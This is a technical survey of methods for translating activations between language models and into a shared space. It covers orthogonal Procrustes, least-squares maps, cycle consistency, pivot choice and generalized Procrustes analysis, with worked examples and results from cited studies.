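# Mapping the internal representations of several language models into one shared space

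## Activations, coordinates and maps between two models

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. While processing a text, it represents each piece as a long vector of numbers. Many researchers study how these models work by reading meaning out of those vectors, or by altering them and observing how the output changes. However, their findings apply only to the model they studied. A second model may hold nearly the same information, but its vectors usually have a different length and their coordinates have different meanings, so a detector for toxic language that works on the first model does not work on the second. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) point out in *One Adapter Pair per Model* that researchers have to rebuild such tools for each new model.

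One way around this is to use a shared space, a common coordinate system with a separate map into it from each model. Researchers can then build a tool once, in the common coordinates, and check whether something they found in one model also appears in the others. Any shared space builds on methods for translating between two models and on the evidence that such translation works.

### Activations and matched inputs

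A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token gets a vector, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The vector at one layer and one token is called an activation. The number of layers and the length of the activations vary between models. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers, while Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096. Comparing two models therefore involves choosing a layer in each, often by relative depth, such as halfway through.

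To compare the models, a researcher gives both the same texts and stacks the activations into two tables, X for model A and Y for model B. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same text. All the maps below start from these matched inputs.

Whole texts are easy to match between models, but single tokens are awkward because each model family has its own tokenizer. One tokenizer may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), step through both token sequences together to find windows that decode to the same text, and keep only the activation at the last token of each window. Because a model processes text from left to right, they hope this activation includes information from the rest of the window. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extend the procedure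 to any number of models. Kim and Han's group use a simpler method, reading activations only at points in the text where every tokenizer has a boundary. Such points are plentiful, and when Kim and colleagues later added a new model, at least 99.83% of the points they had already chosen were boundaries for it too.

Other studies avoid the problem by averaging the activations over a whole sentence. This gives one row per text but obscures anything that depends on a particular word.

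### The same information in different coordinates

Suppose a layer multiplies an activation h, written as a row of numbers, by a weight matrix W. If we rotate every activation with a rotation matrix R and replace W with RᵀW, the layer still computes (hR)(RᵀW) = hW. This works because Rᵀ, the transpose of R, undoes the rotation. With the same change made throughout, the rotated model gives the same output on every text, and both versions score equally on the training objective. Reordering the coordinates is a special case of this rotation.

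If layers only multiplied activations by matrices, any invertible matrix could replace R. But language models also rescale activations by their length before using them, and only rotations and reflections preserve all lengths. This is some reason to look for a rotation between two models first. However, the argument shows only that two models with the same information *could* differ by a rotation. Models with different data, widths and training histories might differ in many other ways, so one has to fit a map to find out.

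### Linear and orthogonal maps

The simplest map between two models is the matrix W that minimises the squared error ‖XW − Y‖², summed over all texts and coordinates. When the columns of X are linearly independent, the solution is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. An affine map adds a constant vector to account for the difference between the two models' average activations; subtracting each model's average beforehand has the same effect. Activations have thousands of coordinates, many of which carry overlapping information, so researchers usually add a ridge penalty, which discourages large entries in W and keeps the solution stable. A linear map can connect models of different widths, and can stretch some directions and flatten others.

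An orthogonal map has much less freedom. It is a square matrix R with RᵀR = I, in other words a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and it preserves every distance and angle. Both models need the same width. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, get there by padding the shorter vectors or by keeping only the directions along which activations vary most. (They also warn that separately fitted maps can contradict one another once there are three models.)

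Finding the best R is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Expanding the squared error gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term does not contain R, since a rotation changes no lengths. That leaves the trace, which should be as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on, none of them negative. Apply it to XᵀY. Reordering the product inside the trace turns it into tr(ZΣ), with Z = VᵀRᵀU, and this equals z₁₁σ₁ + z₂₂σ₂ + … . Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is itself orthogonal, which means none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum reaches its maximum when Z is the identity, and that happens when R = UVᵀ.

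A made-up example with four texts and two coordinates shows both kinds of map. Model B's activations are model A's activations rotated by 90 degrees, with one direction stretched by 50%.

| Text | Model A | Model B | A after rotation | A after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, −2) | (0, −3) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
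| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Here XᵀY has rows (0, 12) and (−2, 0). Its singular value decomposition has U = I, singular values 12 and 2, and Vᵀ with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so R = UVᵀ is the quarter turn. The least-squares matrix has rows (0, 1.5) and (−1, 0), so it also reproduces the stretch.

The linear map fits exactly, but it can change the angles between texts. If model A places a fifth text at (2, 1), at an angle of 26.6 degrees from text 1, the rotation keeps that angle, while the linear map narrows it to 18.4 degrees. The narrowing is correct if the stretch is a real difference between the models, but it needlessly distorts model A's geometry if the stretch reflects noise in the texts used for fitting.

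### Measuring whether a map works

Retrieval accuracy, or R@1, is the share of texts for which model A's activation, once translated, is closer to model B's activation for the same text than to any of B's other activations. Closeness is usually measured by angle. In the table, both maps score 100%. Without a map the score is zero, because A's vector for text 1 points in the same direction as B's vector for text 4. R@1 is hard to interpret without knowing the size and make-up of the candidate pool, since a random guess among 4,096 candidates is right on average once in 4,096 tries, and near-paraphrases are harder to tell apart than unrelated sentences.

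The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely the translation reproduces the target. It is one minus the ratio of the squared error to the total squared variation of B's activations around their average. In the example, the rotation leaves a squared error of 2 out of a total of 20, so its FVE is 0.9, while the linear map's FVE is 1. The two measures can differ because a translation can be accurate enough to tell texts apart while falling far short of reproducing each activation in full.

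Both measures are purely geometric, whereas stitching tests whether one model can use another's translated activations. Researchers run model A up to some layer, translate the activation, feed it to the upper layers of model B and look at the output. Lenc and Vedaldi applied the idea to image networks in 2015. The term has since been extended to simpler tests, such as replacing the activation at a single token, or training a classifier on one model and applying it to another's translated activations. A successful stitch does not prove that the two models compute in the same way.

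### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers the best-known reason to expect maps between models to work even when the models were trained differently. It proposed that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, whatever their objectives and whether they learn from text or images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that fewer representations can handle every task as the number of tasks grows, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

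Huh and colleagues mainly compare two models by listing an item's ten nearest neighbours in each and measuring how much the lists overlap. Among 78 image models, the overlap was greater between models that did well on more tasks. Using Wikipedia images and their captions, the researchers also found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its neighbour lists match those of image models. But the overlap between text and image models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers left open whether this reflects strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with most of the difference unexplained.

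Researchers have since disagreed about how strong the evidence for convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming" and treats only the endpoint of convergence as unsettled. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the evidence was an artefact. Many similarity scores rise with the width of the models even when their activations are unrelated, and the usual practice of reporting the best score among all pairs of layers favours deep models. To correct for this, they shuffled which text belongs to which image, repeated the whole calculation and counted only similarity above that baseline. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, while the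 correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute even that. In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest one percent, and they are often not very near because the collection holds nothing closer. When Koepke's group enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a text model's ten nearest neighbours and an image model's dropped from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap within the nearest one percent stayed stable. So text and image models agree on broad categories but differ on finer distinctions. The upward trend in alignment has also flattened, with recent language models aligning less well with image models than the 2024 trend line predicts from their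 scores on reasoning tests.

The same study is rather encouraging for maps between language models. Pairs of models of the same kind, text with text or image with image, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. When six language models read long captions of photographs from a single category, their rankings of caption similarity correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues' criticism mostly concerns agreement between text and images.

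Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found weaker agreement. They compared 16 language models by correlating the distances between pairs of sentences in each model. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of web-text sentences and about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. Their set runs from GPT-2 and older encoder models to recent Llama and Qwen models, and they used different texts and chose layers differently, which may explain part of the gap between their figures and the 0.94 to 0.98 above. They also found that agreement hardly fell when one model was given "The president advised the doctor" and the other was given the reverse, whether they measured it through distances, an orthogonal map or a linear one. Replacing a sentence with its negation cut the correlation of distances from 0.43 to 0.18. Two models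 can therefore score well on overall agreement even if the score barely depends on who did what to whom.

### Rotations between models of different languages

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested a demanding case, models with no language in common. Most of the models come from the Goldfish family of small networks, each trained on a single language with its own vocabulary and texts. For matched inputs, they used about 5,000 translated sentences per language pair and held out a fifth for testing. The non-English training texts contained at most 0.1% English, so leakage between languages can hardly explain the results.

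They fitted three kinds of map between the final layers of nine such models.

| Map | R@1 on held-out sentences | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Orthogonal | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The first row shows how little raw coordinates have in common, even within one family of models. The other rows show the trade-off from the worked example in real data. More flexible maps get closer to the target on average but identify the right sentence less often. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the flexible maps lower the error by stretching the space unevenly, which distorts the angles that retrieval depends on.

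They then tested whether one model can use another's activations after rotation. They gave the English model prompts such as "The capital of France is". They rotated its activations at "France" and used them to replace the German model's activations at the country name in a German sentence about another country, from a chosen layer through the last. This made the capital that completes the English prompt, here "Paris", more probable in the German model in 85% of cases. Activations taken from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random vectors with matching statistics in about 50%. Across five target languages, the success rate for rotated activations ranged from 66 to 85%.

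That is good evidence that the rotation carries usable content, especially as Zhou's group fitted it on whole sentences and never on this task. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The group describes flipping the prediction there, but the success rate counts any rise in the probability of the transplanted answer, including rises too small to change the model's first choice. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get the best results for both the rotation and the ceiling.

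*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports similar evidence from a French-only model. An orthogonal map from that model's word vectors to those of GPT-2, an English model, found the correct translation for 68.84% of held-out words. The figure was 25% for a map to an English model that had the same architecture as the French one but had failed to learn English grammar, even though it was trained on far more text than the French model. These results at most suggest that alignment depends on competence, because the test set had only 48 word pairs and the study included only one failed model.

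### Reading one model through another's output layer

A language model ends in an output head, a matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps from one model's final activations to another's, then used the second model's unchanged output head to produce the words.

Accuracy on simple tasks held up well after translation. A sentiment classifier trained on Google's Gemini text vectors scored 94.5% on those vectors and 93.1% on translated OpenAI vectors. On 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 69% when it answered through the output head of Llama-3.2-1B, a much weaker model. Llama scored 42% by itself and 28% through Qwen's head. The knowledge evidently comes from the model that supplies the activations, and the other model's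 head only has to turn it into a letter from A to D.

Generating free text was harder. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the text correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenizers split a text at the same places. The best pairs scored 60 to 70% as high on quality as an ordinary single model, while pairs with very different tokenizers produced gibberish. One would expect this at the last layer, where an activation has to specify the next token in a particular vocabulary.

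Gorbett and Jana also tested the map at different depths in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. At the last layer, multiple-choice accuracy was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% the other way, but at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth it was zero. They take this as a sign that the models are compatible only at the output stage, which is not evidence of shared reasoning. That inference seems too strong because, as they describe the test, the translated activation goes straight to the output head at every depth, and an output head is fitted to final-layer activations. Llama's own middle-layer activations might do just as badly on this test. A fairer test would pass the translated activation through Llama's remaining layers.

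Other results suggest that the effect is not confined to the top layers. In the monolingual models, retrieval after rotation was best in the middle layers, with 98.1% for English and French at layer 8 of 12. Kim's group also works with activations from halfway up the network, and reports that another model's upper layers can produce predictions from a translated activation.

Kim and colleagues also found that linear compatibility varies sharply from model to model. They first fitted a ridge map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2-3B and measured R@1 in a pool of 4,096 texts. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. They continued with high-scoring models, so their later results apply to compatible models and don't show how common such models are.

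## Why separately fitted maps can contradict one another

With a separate map for each pair of three models, a researcher can translate an activation from model 1 to model 3 either directly or through model 2. The two results usually differ, even when each map works well by itself. A researcher who has found a direction for toxic language in model 1 and wants its counterpart in model 3 then has two candidates and no obvious way to choose between them.

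Cycle consistency means that all routes from one model to another give the same translation. Let Tᵢⱼ be the matrix that turns model i's activations into model j's. Activations are rows, so maps apply from left to right, and consistency requires TᵢⱼTⱼₖ = Tᵢₖ for any models i, j and k, including repeats. *Distributed methods for synchronization of orthogonal matrices over graphs* (2017) mentions the equivalent condition that translating around any closed loop of models leads back to the starting point. True changes of coordinates always have this property, but *On Transitive Consistency for Linear Invertible Transformations between Euclidean Coordinate Systems* (Thunberg, Bernard and Goncalves, 2015) points out that maps estimated from data lack it.

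### Consistent maps factor through a common space

Invertible pairwise maps are consistent exactly when they all pass through one common space. *A Solution for Multi-Alignment by Transformation Synchronisation* (Bernard, Thunberg and colleagues, 2014) gives a short proof and applies the result to aligning shapes in computer vision.

Suppose first that a common space exists. Each model i has an invertible matrix Aᵢ that carries its activations into that space. To translate from i to j, one goes in with Aᵢ and comes out with the inverse of Aⱼ, so Tᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼ⁻¹. A detour through a third model then cancels:

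TᵢⱼTⱼₖ = AᵢAⱼ⁻¹AⱼAₖ⁻¹ = AᵢAₖ⁻¹ = Tᵢₖ.

Conversely, consistent maps always factor through a common space. Using the same model three times in the consistency condition gives TᵢᵢTᵢᵢ = Tᵢᵢ, and since Tᵢᵢ is invertible, it must be the identity. Then TᵢⱼTⱼᵢ = Tᵢᵢ = I, so Tⱼᵢ is the inverse of Tᵢⱼ. If we use any one model's space as the common space, say model 1's, and set Aᵢ = Tᵢ₁, then Tᵢⱼ = Tᵢ₁T₁ⱼ = AᵢAⱼ⁻¹.

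The common space in this proof is model 1's coordinate system, but many others would work. If we replace every Aᵢ with AᵢQ, for any invertible Q, Q cancels out of every translation. The translations therefore don't determine which axes the common space should have, and a researcher who wants to interpret a single axis needs another reason to prefer it.

A common space also needs far fewer maps. Mapping each of M models directly to every other takes M(M−1) maps, so ten models need 90, compared with ten maps into a common space. An eleventh model adds 20 pairwise maps or one map into the common space. Orthogonal maps halve the number of pairwise maps needed, because the transpose of each map reverses it, but the number still grows quadratically.

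### Three rotations that cannot all be right

A small made-up example shows how a conflict can arise without any noise. Three models process the same four inputs.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

Model 1 only separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. Model 2 separates input 1 from input 3 along one axis, and input 2 from input 4 along the other. Model 3 separates input 1 from input 3 and places inputs 2 and 4 at the origin.

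We allow only rotations, because reflections would fit equally well here. If an input has activation (a, b) in one model and (c, d) in another, let C be the sum of ac + bd over the inputs and S the sum of ad − bc. After a rotation by θ, the total agreement between the two models is C cos θ + S sin θ. From model 1 to model 2, C and S are both 2, so the best angle is 45°. From model 2 to model 3, and also from model 1 to model 3, C is 2 and S is 0, so the best angle is 0°. Mapping model 1 to model 3 through model 2 therefore rotates model 1's activations by 45°, while the direct map leaves them unchanged.

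A joint fit looks for one rotation per model into a common space, chosen to minimise the total squared error over all three pairs. Generalized Procrustes analysis does this for large models, but here it can be done by hand. If α is the rotation from model 1 to model 2 and β the rotation from model 2 to model 3, the total agreement is

2√2 cos(α − 45°) + 2 cos β + 2 cos(α + β).

This is largest when β = −α/2 and cos α − sin α = sin(α/2), which gives α ≈ 33.3°. The three rotations are then about 33.3° from 1 to 2, −16.7° from 2 to 3 and 16.7° from 1 to 3, and both routes from 1 to 3 agree up to rounding. But the rotations now differ from their pairwise optima by 11.7°, 16.7° and 16.7°, and the total squared error has risen from 6.34 to 6.80. The joint fit has spread the original 45° discrepancy over the three pairs, and no other consistent set of rotations has a smaller total departure.

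### Consistency by construction

A shared space makes translations agree even if the models have no structure in common. If someone used ten random rotations to map ten models into a common space, every route between two models would give the same translation, but the translations would be useless. Because a shared space guarantees cycle consistency "by design", as Achara and colleagues put it, this consistency is not evidence that the models share structure.

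Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) provide a real example in *C²M³*, where they match the neurons of several networks to merge the networks into one. When they matched each pair separately with an earlier method, Git Re-Basin, they found that a network carried around a cycle of models came back with significant errors. With their own method, which maps every network through a common space, the network came back unchanged. The algebra guarantees this result, so better evidence for the common space is that merging several networks through it gave significantly better performance than earlier methods.

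Consistency between maps counts as evidence if the maps could have contradicted one another. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested for such consistency in *Beyond the Readout*, using a single model, Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts text and images. They compared four conditions, giving addition and subtraction problems as either text or images. In each condition, they located a small set of directions that controls the numerical answer. They then fitted a rotation with one overall scale factor for each of the twelve directed pairs of conditions.

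To test the maps, they transplanted answers from one condition to another. Where both the format and the operation changed, the direct maps recovered 0.807 of the effect that the destination's own directions have, and routes through a third condition recovered 0.799. They also replaced the twelve maps with four maps into a common frame, this time in the 13 dimensions that do not affect the digit about to be written. Each map has 79 free parameters, 78 for the rotation and one for the scale. The total fell from 948 parameters to 237, which is three maps' worth rather than four because the axes of the common frame are arbitrary. On numbers left out of the fitting, the separate maps identified the right number among 20 candidates 73.4% of the time, and the common frame did so 74.8% of the time. A more restrictive frame that made addition and subtraction share a map scored 18.1%, so a common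 frame could have failed this test.

These are four conditions in one network, which is an easier case than four separately trained networks. For separately trained models that match images with captions, such as CLIP and FLAVA, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rotations between models remain consistent around cycles and under composition. Achara and colleagues compared separate and joint rotations for ten sentence encoders, one per language. The separate rotations found the right translation 43.0% of the time and the joint ones 43.3%, so any conflict between the separate rotations accounted for very little of the error.

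### Regression maps shrink at every step

Least-squares maps also fail to compose for another reason, which applies even if all the models carry the same signal. For example, three models might each give one number per text, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of models. This would happen if each number were a shared signal plus some noise specific to that model. The least-squares map from any model to any other then multiplies by 0.8, shrinking the value because part of what makes a text stand out in one model is noise that the other doesn't share.

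If a text has the value 2 in model 1, the direct map predicts 1.6 in model 3. Mapping through model 2 predicts 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. Going from model 1 to model 2 and back also gives 1.28 instead of 2. More data would not remove these discrepancies, because 0.8 is the correct slope for each map. The two routes to model 3 would agree only if the correlation between models 1 and 3 were 0.64, meaning that these models share nothing beyond what model 2's value predicts.

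When the space has many dimensions, the shrinkage is uneven, so it also changes angles. Suppose the models' correlation is 0.9 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An activation with equal parts of both lies at 45° to each. One step turns it to 29° from the first direction, where the models agree best, and a second step turns it to 17°. A ridge penalty adds to the effect because it shrinks the map further.

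Juan and colleagues' scale factors show this shrinkage in practice. For addition, they multiplied vectors by 0.639 when mapping from text to images and by 1.283 when mapping back, so a round trip multiplies them by 0.82. For least-squares scales, this product should equal the squared correlation between the two sets of vectors after rotation. They report a cosine similarity of 0.902 for addition, which gives 0.81 when squared. They interpret the factor of about 0.65 as a sign that the model represents numbers from images on a smaller scale. That is probably right, but part of the reduction comes from shrinkage. Dividing the text-to-image scale by the image-to-text scale and taking the square root cancels the shrinkage, and shows that the image vectors are about 0.71 times as long as the text vectors.

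A pure rotation avoids the problem because it preserves length. In the one-dimensional example it would multiply by 1. Its mean squared error would be 0.40, slightly higher than the regression's 0.36, but the maps would undo each other exactly. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) argued in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* that a self-consistent linear map has to be orthogonal. They worked with word vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word of a language, and compared words across languages by translating one vector and taking its dot product with the other. If the result must be the same whichever word is translated, the map back has to be the transpose of the map out, W. If a round trip must also return every word vector to its starting point, then WᵀW = I.

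The argument depends on using the same dot product in both directions, since any invertible matrix paired with its inverse also returns every vector to its starting point. Still, requiring the map to be orthogonal helped in practice. With a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs, an orthogonal map translated 36.9% of test words correctly from English to Italian, compared with 33.8% for least squares. From Italian to English, the figures were 32.2% and 24.9%. However, orthogonality only ensures consistent round trips between two models. The rotations in the three-model example all have exact inverses, but applying them in sequence around the triangle still doesn't return a vector to its starting point.

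### Information lost on the way

The maps so far have all been invertible, but maps between real models often are not. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have fewer dimensions than Llama-3-8B's, so a linear map from one Llama-sized model to another through Qwen must lose some directions, no matter how well it is fitted.

The same limit applies within a shared space. When maps lose information, each model needs an encoder Eᵢ into the space and a separate decoder Dᵢ out of it. Direct translation from i to k is then EᵢDₖ, while the route through model j is

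EᵢDⱼEⱼDₖ.

The two are equal only if DⱼEⱼ, the map from the shared space into model j and back, changes nothing that affects the output in model k. If model j cannot represent some distinction, every route through it loses that distinction. A shared space with lossy encoders and decoders still gives one direct translation for each pair of models, but it is not exactly cycle-consistent. Even encoding an activation and decoding it back into the same model may change it.

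*Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?* (Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2019) gives a simple example from a Greek–Italian word list built by going through English. Greek has several forms of the adjective for "peaceful", depending on gender and number, and all of them translate to the one English word, which in turn translates to the Italian *pacifico*, *pacifica* and *pacifici*. Going through English loses the difference between singular and plural, although both Greek and Italian mark it. Anastasopoulos and Neubig used grammatical tags to remove mismatched forms, which eliminated about 60% of the entries in the 2,964 dictionaries they could filter.

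In cases like this, it makes sense to require less than full consistency. *Synchronisation of Partial Multi-Matchings via Non-negative Factorisations* (2018) covers matching features between objects when some features have no counterpart. It allows a chain of matches that leads back to the starting object to lose a feature, but not to return it as a different one. The analogous standard for activations would allow mapping through other models to weaken or delete a component, but not to turn it into another.

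### Using one model as the pivot

A popular shortcut is to use one model's representation space as the shared space. Researchers fit a map from every other model to this pivot and translate between any two models by going through it. This takes only M − 1 maps for M models. If the maps are invertible, the translations are consistent, because there is only one route between any two models. Measuring inconsistency requires a second route, so researchers must also fit at least one map directly between two models other than the pivot.

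In the three-model example, the choice of pivot changes the translations.

| Method | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits (inconsistent) | 45° | 0° | 0° | 6.34 |
| Joint fit | 33.3° | −16.7° | 16.7° | 6.80 |
| Model 1 as pivot | 45° | −45° | 0° | 7.51 |
| Model 2 as pivot | 45° | 0° | 45° | 7.51 |
| Model 3 as pivot | 0° | 0° | 0° | 8.00 |

A pivot keeps the two maps that involve it at their best angles and puts the entire 45° discrepancy on the remaining pair. Bernard and colleagues warn that aligning everything to one reference object introduces a bias. Aligning to the average of all objects avoids this bias, but they note that the usual iterative method can fail when the pairwise maps are noisy. Their method computes a consistent set of maps directly from all the pairwise ones, without iteration. A pivot's bias comes from the fitting,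 not the choice of axes, since after a joint fit one can express the whole shared space in model 1's coordinates without changing any translation.

Anastasopoulos and Neubig measured how much the choice of pivot matters for word vectors, where most work uses English. They aligned ten languages repeatedly, each time with a different pivot, and tested word translation on all 90 directed pairs. English was the best pivot for only 17 pairs. Accuracy averaged 36.0% with English and 37.3% with the best pivot for each pair. The second figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best pivots using the test results.

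The choice of pivot made a larger difference when the aligned vectors were used to label parts of speech. A program trained on Portuguese and then applied to Galician labelled 36.5% of the words correctly with Portuguese as the pivot, but 23.8% with Galician. Across the language pairs studied, a pivot's performance at translation had almost no correlation with its performance at labelling. A pivot that doesn't appear to hurt retrieval may therefore still make a probe less accurate.

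### Word vectors in eleven languages

In *Unsupervised Hyperalignment for Multilingual Word Embeddings*, Alaux, Grave and colleagues (2018) studied language pairs that do not include the pivot. For example, a map fitted directly between Italian and Portuguese translated 78.1% of words correctly, while combining separate maps from each language to English, the pivot, gave 70.7%.

To fix this, they kept English as the reference but fitted all the maps at once, so that every pair of languages would line up in the common space. They used vectors trained on Wikipedia for eleven languages and no bilingual dictionary, so the method also had to work out which words correspond. For pairs without English, average translation accuracy rose from 51.7% with separate maps to 55.3% with the joint fit. The gain was 2.4 points among the Romance languages, which already aligned well with English, and 4.6 points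 between Germanic and Slavic languages. In tests on five of the languages, accuracy to and from English barely changed, rising from 74.9% to 75.2%.

Both versions translate through a single space, so both are cycle-consistent, but accuracy improved on pairs that the separate fits had ignored. The researchers could trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others by changing the weight they gave each pair. They had given extra weight to pairs that include English. With equal weights, accuracy on the other pairs rose further, from 55.3% to 56.9%, while accuracy on translation to and from English dropped from 69.4% to 65.5% on the same measure. As with the three rotations, someone has to decide which pairs should have more of the error.

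The averages probably understate the harm done by pivoting through English. For language pairs without an existing test dictionary, Alaux and colleagues built one by going through English, which they acknowledge is equivalent to translating through a pivot. A test built this way cannot measure the loss of distinctions that English does not make. The Italian–Portuguese figures do not have this problem because that pair had its own dictionary.

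### What a measured inconsistency can reveal

Before investigating a gap between the direct and the indirect route, one should rule out more mundane explanations. Refitting the maps on a different sample of texts shows how much of the gap is noise. Using rotations, or comparing only angles, removes the effect of overall shrinkage. Sending an activation into the intermediate model and back shows how much is lost there. Comparing the translated activations is also better than comparing the matrices, because activations hardly vary in some directions, and two maps can differ greatly in those directions with little effect on the translated activations. Juan and colleagues similarly note of their own result that routes that agree on the observed numbers need not be equal as matrices.

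If a gap remains after all this, it suggests that different pairs of models share different information. In the three-model example, models 1 and 2 share information about all four inputs, while model 3 carries no information about inputs 2 and 4. Fitting on subsets of the inputs can reveal this. With inputs 1 and 3 alone, the best rotation from model 1 to model 2 is 0°, and all three maps are consistent. With inputs 2 and 4 alone, it is 90°. The 45° rotation was a compromise, because no single rotation can express both relationships. With real models, a researcher could group texts by topic or language, fit maps on each group separately, and see which group produces the gap.

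Three models form only one loop, so if the maps around it are inconsistent, there is no way to tell which map is wrong. More models give more loops, and a map that appears in all the inconsistent ones is probably the faulty one. Maps can also be perfectly consistent when the models share only one narrow distinction, so consistency is weak evidence of shared content unless the maps are also accurate on held-out texts.

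A direct map between two models is not always better than translating through a shared space. Achara and colleagues studied two image classifiers trained on very different views of the same data, with 85% of the images replaced by outlines. The direct rotation between the two models worked poorly. As the researchers added ordinary models to a joint fit and translated through the shared space, a classifier carried from one of the two models to the other became steadily more accurate, so the pair had more in common than their direct map could recover.

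## A shared space built from rotations

One can work out the joint fit by hand for three models in two dimensions, but for real models researchers use generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA), which the statistician John Gower published in 1975. GPA gives each model one orthogonal map into a common space. The average of all the models defines that space, so no single model is the pivot.

### Two alternating steps

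Suppose M models have processed the same N texts, and their activations all have the same length. Let Xₘ be model m's table of activations, with one row per text, after subtracting the model's average activation from every row. GPA looks for one orthogonal matrix Ωₘ per model and one table U that together minimise

Σₘ ‖XₘΩₘ − U‖².

Row i of U is the consensus position of text i. There is no general formula for the best matrices and the best U together, but either is easy to find once the other is fixed. GPA therefore alternates between two steps:

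1. Keep the matrices and set U to the average of the rotated tables, U = (1/M) Σₘ XₘΩₘ. For each text, the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the M rotated activations.
2. Keep U and rotate each model towards it. This is the ordinary orthogonal Procrustes problem with U as the target, so Ωₘ = ABᵀ, where AΣBᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XₘᵀU.

Neither step can increase the total error, and the error cannot fall below zero, so it eventually settles. Comparing every model with the average also amounts to comparing every model with every other. When U is the average,

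Σₘ ‖XₘΩₘ − U‖² = (1/M) Σ ‖XₘΩₘ − XₙΩₙ‖²,

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of models. GPA thus minimises the total squared error over all pairs and gives each pair the same weight.

Applied to the three-model example, in which the separately fitted rotations disagreed by 45°, GPA needs only a few passes.

| Pass | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Total squared error over the three pairs |
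|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 0° | 0° | 8.00 |
| 1 | 14.0° | −14.0° | 0° | 6.83 |
| 2 | 16.3° | −16.3° | 0° | 6.80 |
| Limit | 16.7° | −16.7° | 0° | 6.80 |

Translating from model 1 to model 2 means rotating by 16.7° into the common space and then undoing model 2's rotation of −16.7°, which adds another 16.7°. The total, 33.4°, matches the 33.3° from the joint fit by hand up to rounding.

The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so the map from model n to model m through the shared space is ΩₙΩₘᵀ. Achara and colleagues print the product in the opposite order, which is correct for activations written as columns, but the procedure in their appendix uses the order given here.

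### The average as a barycentre

Some papers describe the same method as computing a barycentre, an idea explained in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026). Two tables of activations, X and Y, count as the same shape if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The distance between two shapes is the error that remains after the best rotation or reflection, which is the smallest value of ‖XR − Y‖ over all orthogonal R. U is the shape with the smallest sum of squared distances to the shapes of all the models. Mathematicians call this the barycentre or Fréchet mean, and for ordinary points it is the average.

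The method's main assumption is that lengths and angles in a model's representation space carry information, but the orientation of its coordinates does not. Hosseini and colleagues therefore reject general linear maps, which can hide real differences in geometry by changing lengths and angles.

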